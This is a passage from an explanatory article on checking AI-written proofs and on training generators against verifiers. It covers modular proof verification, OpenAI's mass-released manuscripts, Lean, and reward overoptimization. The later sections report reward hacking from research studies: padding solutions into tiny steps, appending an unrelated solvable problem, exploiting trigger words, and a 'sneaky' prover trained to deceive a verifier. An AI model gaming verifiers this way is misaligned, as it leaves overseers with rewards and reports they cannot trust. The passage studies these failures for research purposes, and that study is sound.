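The paper's headline claim is a gain of 25.2% over the best ORMs, which is the difference in percentage points from the 8-billion-parameter ORM on MATH. The 6.6-point gain over Qwen3-4B is more informative because the two verifiers are the same size and from the same family. That gain combines the effects of Python, the two directions and the extra training, and these figures don't show how much each contributed. The PRM was still better on GSM8K, and on AIME it was behind by two problems out of 30.

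### Proofs in checkable pieces

Part of what makes a formal proof easy to check is its structure, and a proof in ordinary language can have that too. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, divide a proof into modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument connecting them. The procedure uses a language model throughout:

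1. The model rewrites the proof as modules and records which ones rely on which. Circular dependencies aren't allowed.
2. It can compare the rewritten version with the original and repair any differences.
3. It checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct.
4. It reviews the reported errors and decides which ones are serious enough to count.
5. The system repeats the process several times and rejects the proof if any run finds an error.

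One olympiad proof showed that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treated this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which doesn't follow, because the set could contain 1 and −2. The verifier caught this error when the earlier result was written out as a premise next to the lemma.

On the 200 solutions in Hard2Verify, eight runs of the modular method with GPT-5.4 mini caught about 90% of the wrong steps, roughly the same as eight ordinary checks, but flagged 28% fewer correct steps as wrong. On 100 research papers with errors that their authors later corrected, both methods still missed about 40% of the known errors after eight runs, although the modular method did better.

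The most detailed test used GPT-5.5 on 16 research-level proofs in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. A verifier had to locate each error and explain it. One modular run found 66% of the errors and one ordinary check found 54%, a difference of about three errors. Their shares of false alarms were nearly equal. More runs raised the modular figure to 71% but barely changed the ordinary one, as one would expect if repeated ordinary checks keep missing the same errors.

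A modular run takes many more calls than an ordinary check, so the comparison somewhat favours the modular method. The method also does not guarantee a correct verdict, because the model can rewrite a proof unfaithfully or accept a false module when it makes the same mistake as the generator. Barkallah and colleagues recommend full formalization where feasible.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's mathematical work in 2026 illustrates the difference between informal and formally checked proofs. In February, OpenAI published informal proofs for the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by research mathematicians. After expert feedback, it considered at least five likely to be correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. In August, it released ten more results with formal proofs in Lean, according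 to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*.

The October release was far larger and only partly formalized. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October, OpenAI announced results from an unreleased model. The repository contains 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, from about 4,000 problems posed to the model. They include claimed proofs of famous conjectures, such as the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science. Mathematicians had not confirmed these proofs when International Business Times published *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

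About 42% of the main results, or roughly 156 of the 372, have a complete Lean proof. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, so a proof could be of a different theorem from the one intended. These results still needed only that comparison, while someone still had to check the proofs themselves for the other 216 or so.

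OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the error in an internal audit and also revised 14 other manuscripts. The proof checker Lean would have rejected the faulty step if the argument had been formalized.

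Experts had barely begun to read the 722 manuscripts, so the three withdrawals don't give an error rate. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and that he worries mainly about results without Lean proofs. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, number theory, considered seven relevant, and found only one that had been verified in Lean.

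Asking another model doesn't settle much. Melissa Lee of Monash University asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results, and its answer described the result as a serious hallucination, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). The result could be wrong, or the model could be unable to check the proof.

A Lean proof can also certify a theorem without certifying the paper that comes with it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a written proof and Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, found that the two don't match. In Lemma 8.6, for example, the written proof states a stronger estimate than the Lean code proves. The Lean proof evidently works without the stronger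 estimate, but the written argument may need it.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If Hansen is right, the theorem is true, but mathematicians can't rely on the paper to learn why.

### How far this goes beyond mathematics

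For proofs already written in Lean, the kernel almost completely satisfies the second sense of "exceed", catching the errors of a stronger model. It has practically no problem-solving ability, yet it rejects every invalid step and accepts every valid proof that it has the time and memory to check. It can't check an informal proof until someone translates it into Lean. A failed translation doesn't show that the proof is wrong, since Lean's libraries may lack the necessary definitions.

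Barkallah and colleagues say that formalizing research can take experts months or years, even with substantial help from AI. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes result and 17 hours to formalize and check it. The time needed seems to be falling quickly, at least for a company with OpenAI's computing power. Even so, OpenAI released more than half of its October results without Lean proofs.

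Software has a close equivalent to proof checking when its requirements are precise enough to state as a theorem. Most requirements aren't, so programmers rely on tests. In medicine, law, history and most of experimental science, no set of rules can establish whether a conclusion is right. Deduction alone can't show that a drug works or that a witness is truthful.

Tools can still check parts of such work, including calculations, quotations and references, but passing a check is little evidence that the rest is correct. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee ran an automatic citation check on their eight proofs. It found real papers matching 16 of the 22 references, but none of the proofs reached a correct answer.

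## Training the generator against a verifier

Using a verifier for reinforcement learning, rather than only to pick among finished solutions, changes how the generator writes them. The verifier's scores become rewards, so training makes the kinds of solution that score well more common, including wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. A false positive rate measured before training may therefore not hold for the trained generator.

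In the earlier example, a verifier accepts 18 of 20 correct solutions and 16 of 80 wrong ones. Suppose in each round of training, the generator learns to write each kind of solution in proportion to how often the verifier accepted it. If the verifier's errors are random, every wrong solution has a 20% chance of passing. But the same 16 acceptances could also occur if one wrong solution uses a trick that always passes and the other 79 pass 19% of the time. A test before training would hardly distinguish the two cases.

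| Rounds of training | Correct, random errors | Correct, with the trick | Accepted, with the trick | FPR, with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 34% | 20% |
| 1 | 53% | 53% | 59% | 24% |
| 4 | 99% | 92% | 90% | 92% |
| 10 | 100% | 87% | 91% | 100% |
| 30 | 100% | 46% | 95% | 100% |
| 50 | 100% | 9% | 99% | 100% |

Resampling with this verifier can't raise accuracy above 53%, the verifier's precision on the original solutions. Training can exceed that limit because each round starts from a better mix of solutions. When the generator can use the trick, however, accuracy peaks at about 92% and then collapses, while the share of accepted solutions keeps rising. Solutions that use the trick displace correct ones because they always pass, whereas the verifier rejects one correct solution in ten. If the verifier accepted every correct solution, the trick would level off at about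 5% of the generator's output.

### Rising scores and falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this effect carefully. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. They had the gold model label 100,000 pairs of responses and used most of these to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The prompts were general instructions, so the gold scores measure predicted human preference, not correctness.

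They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the new distribution of responses matches the original and grows as the two move apart. For best-of-N it is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 samples. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, these curves fit the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

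The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. For best-of-N, quality peaks at a distance of $\alpha/2\beta$, where it reaches $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Halving $\beta$ therefore doubles both the peak quality and the distance at which it occurs. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, quality would peak with about 1,400 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

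Larger proxies reached higher gold scores, and the constants changed smoothly with proxy size. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Above that number, more data raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but training for four passes over the same data was no better than training for one.

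A stronger generator did not exploit the proxy more. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less than the 1.2-billion one, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. This is mildly encouraging for checking stronger models, although the result comes from only two generator sizes, both small by current standards. A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard, worked no better than stopping training early.

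The decline in gold scores also shows that the proxy's errors weren't just independent, normally distributed noise. Such noise would slow the gains but never reverse them, as in Reddy and Karmakar's formula.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-N experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They prove that in an idealised model with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true quality is at most

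$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality and $p$ is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37%. In their experiments over that range, the peak gold score closely followed the square root of $\ln M$. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ itself fitted almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted existing responses, so these results don't cover a generator that changes during training.

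### When errors slow learning and when they ruin it

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces predicted preference with an automatic check, such as comparing the final result with an answer key. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in such checks and finds that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the generator can learn to trigger the errors.

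Random errors weaken the training signal by a simple factor. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several solutions to a problem and compares each reward with the group's average. A correct solution earns an average reward equal to the TPR, and a wrong one earns the FPR. Subtracting the group average leaves only the difference between them,

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}.$$

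With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, $J$ is 0.7. If half of the solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.55, so correct solutions score 0.35 above it on average and wrong ones 0.35 below. With a perfect verifier, these gaps would be 0.5, so 70% of the signal remains. If $J$ is 0, the generator learns nothing, and if $J$ is negative, training makes the generator worse.

GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, which makes false positives more harmful on hard problems. In a large group with 1% correct solutions, a perfect verifier separates correct from wrong solutions by about ten standard deviations. The verifier in the example separates them by only 1.7, because most of the variation in rewards comes from its errors.

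Generators can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, even though $J$ was still 0.4. Random errors can also lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a KL penalty limits how much the generator can change.

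Qwen's tolerance may not be typical. Another study trained the related Qwen2.5-Math-7B with completely random rewards, and its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Given the first 60% of a question's text, the model could also fill in the rest for over half of the benchmark's questions, so it had probably seen them before. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a generator, 44 used a Qwen model.

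Exploitable errors are much more dangerous. In one controlled experiment, the verifier accepted any response containing "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. When the verifier accepted any response that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because using it earned less reward than answering correctly.

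Generators also find triggers that nobody planted. In one case, a language model judge tended to approve responses that began like reasoning, and 94% of the generator's outputs became "Thought Process:". With another judge, training collapsed in five of ten runs on MATH, mostly to empty responses.

Answer-matching rules usually make the opposite error. On mathematics, they rarely accept a wrong answer but reject 7% to 14% of correct ones, often because of formatting. These rejections slow training but don't reward wrong answers. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that popularised RLVR in 2025, chose rule-based rewards because they resist exploitation. Gupta and Joshi consider that choice sound. They also report that one learned verifier, although far more accurate than a rule-based checker in tests, improved the trained generator by only 0.8 points.

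### Rewards for individual steps

Step scores give the generator more to learn from than a single verdict, but they also give it more ways to raise its reward without solving the problem. In *SPARK*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards from their 14-billion-parameter verifiers, which had been trained on a larger model's majority verdicts.

At first, the reward was the verifier's final verdict after checking the steps. Within 50 to 100 training steps, nearly every solution received full marks, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell almost to zero. The generator had learned to attempt the given problem and then add an unrelated one that it could solve. In one example, a response to a question about a walk to a coffee shop ended with a correct matrix multiplication, and the verifier gave the whole response full marks. An ORM trained on the same data collapsed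 similarly, but not until about step 400.

Rahman and colleagues stopped this by requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it. They then tried several ways of adding step scores. One formula was

$$r = 0.4 \cdot \frac{\text{steps judged correct}}{\text{all steps}} + 0.6 \cdot \text{verdict}.$$

A solution with one bad step out of five earns 0.32 from the first term. Splitting the four good steps into 38 tiny ones raises that to 0.39 without fixing the bad step. The generator learned to do this, and its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39. When another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the generator put its entire solution into one step.

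With the format rule and a reward based only on the final verdict, training raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for training on the answer key. Training with a version of the verifier that judged steps without explaining its reasoning reached 44.1%. So training against a learned verifier can apparently work better than training on an answer key, perhaps because the verifier also penalises bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. But this verifier had learned from a much larger model than the generator, and two of the benchmarks had only 30 problems each. The generator was also the Qwen model whose training data probably included MATH-500, although random rewards did not improve its accuracy in this setup.

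The best step-level method rewarded a correct solution only for the steps the verifier accepted, and penalized a wrong solution only for the steps the verifier rejected. This raised the average score on three benchmarks from 41.1% to 44.0%. Without an added penalty on the number of steps, this method also led the generator to pad its solutions.

Other PRMs have also failed as rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a 1.5-billion-parameter generator's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. Using the PRM only when every sampled solution was wrong avoided the problem, presumably because a wrong solution with an inflated score could then never be rewarded over a correct one. In another study, 43% of the reward gained in training disappeared when the researchers rephrased the generator's solutions, so much of the gain had come from style.

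### What happens to the gap during training

When one model both writes and checks, training changes both abilities. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this with two equations. Let $U_s$ be the model's uncertainty about its ordinary responses and $U_v$ its uncertainty about the responses it selects after judging them, with lower values counting as better. Then

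$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E,$$

where $E$ grows with the gap $G = U_s - U_v$, and $\alpha > \beta$ because solving improves faster than checking. If $E$ is approximately a linear function of the gap, the gap shrinks exponentially towards a limit, and both abilities level off with it.

Suppose that $U_s$ starts at 1.0 and $U_v$ at 0.6, and that the gap eventually closes completely. If checking never improved, $U_s$ would stop at 0.6. If checking improved half as fast as solving, both values would end at 0.2. A model can therefore become better at solving than it originally was at checking, but the starting gap and the two rates of improvement still limit how good it can get. The theory also predicts that a little help from a different verifier is about equally useful early or late in training, and the team's experimental results matched this prediction.

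The exponential curves fit the experiments well, and Song and colleagues had already seen the gap nearly vanish within a few rounds. But Sun and colleagues assumed the equations rather than deriving them from how networks learn. Low uncertainty also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model can become confidently wrong. And the method considers only responses the model rates highly enough, then selects the one with the lowest uncertainty per token, so some gap is almost guaranteed even if the ratings are worthless.

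*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* compares the accuracy of three Qwen2.5 models after 1,000 steps of training either to solve problems or only to judge their own solutions. An answer key supplied the rewards in both cases. The checking columns show how often each model correctly judged solutions by a different 7-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to check | Checking, untrained | Checking, trained to solve | Checking, trained to check |
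|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The paper also concludes that learning to solve doesn't improve checking. The results for the two smaller models are consistent with this, but training the 7-billion-parameter model to solve improved its checking by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from training it to check.

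Matching ordinary training was also easy for the smallest model, because ordinary training improved it only slightly. With majority voting on MATH-500, the model scored 52.2% untrained, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to check.

The models trained to check wrote much shorter solutions, about a quarter as long for the 7-billion-parameter model. They also recovered better when researchers gave them the start of a solution containing deliberate mistakes, which supports the idea that they had learned to notice errors while solving. Alternating between training to check and training to solve gave the best average for the largest model, 40.3%. For the other two models, it also beat training only to solve.

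### Solutions that a smaller verifier can check

Instead of making the verifier stronger, one can train the generator to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems. The generator, which they call the prover, plays two roles:

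1. A small verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. In its "helpful" role, the prover earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. In its "sneaky" role, it earns rewards for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
4. The next round trains a fresh verifier on a mixture that includes the new solutions, and a fresh prover then trains against it.

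In the sneaky role, the generator looks for verifier errors it can exploit, so that the next verifier can be trained to avoid them. The final measure of success is therefore a low false positive rate on solutions written to deceive the verifier, which is much harder to achieve than a low rate on ordinary mistakes.

In the main experiments, the verifier used about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining computation. Over successive rounds, separately trained attackers needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions. Larger verifiers were harder to fool. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computation. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though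 they could not rule out badly chosen training settings. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation was too weak, and training became unstable.

The game also made solutions easier for people to check. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover was trained only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them less accurately. After the game, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those it had written before any of this training.

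The helpful prover solved substantially more problems than it had at the start, but fewer than the prover trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a "legibility tax" and suggest that a model could avoid it by reasoning freely and then writing a separate proof for the verifier. The game still needs an outside source of truth, an answer key, to determine which solutions are correct.

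Later, DeepSeekMath-V2 also updated its verifier as its proofs improved, but it did not reward a generator for deception. A study in Gupta and Joshi's review came closer to the sneaky role. It searched for phrases that fooled judges and then trained the judges to reject them. This training prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused, but a new search still found phrases that made the retrained judges accept 9% to 31% of wrong responses.
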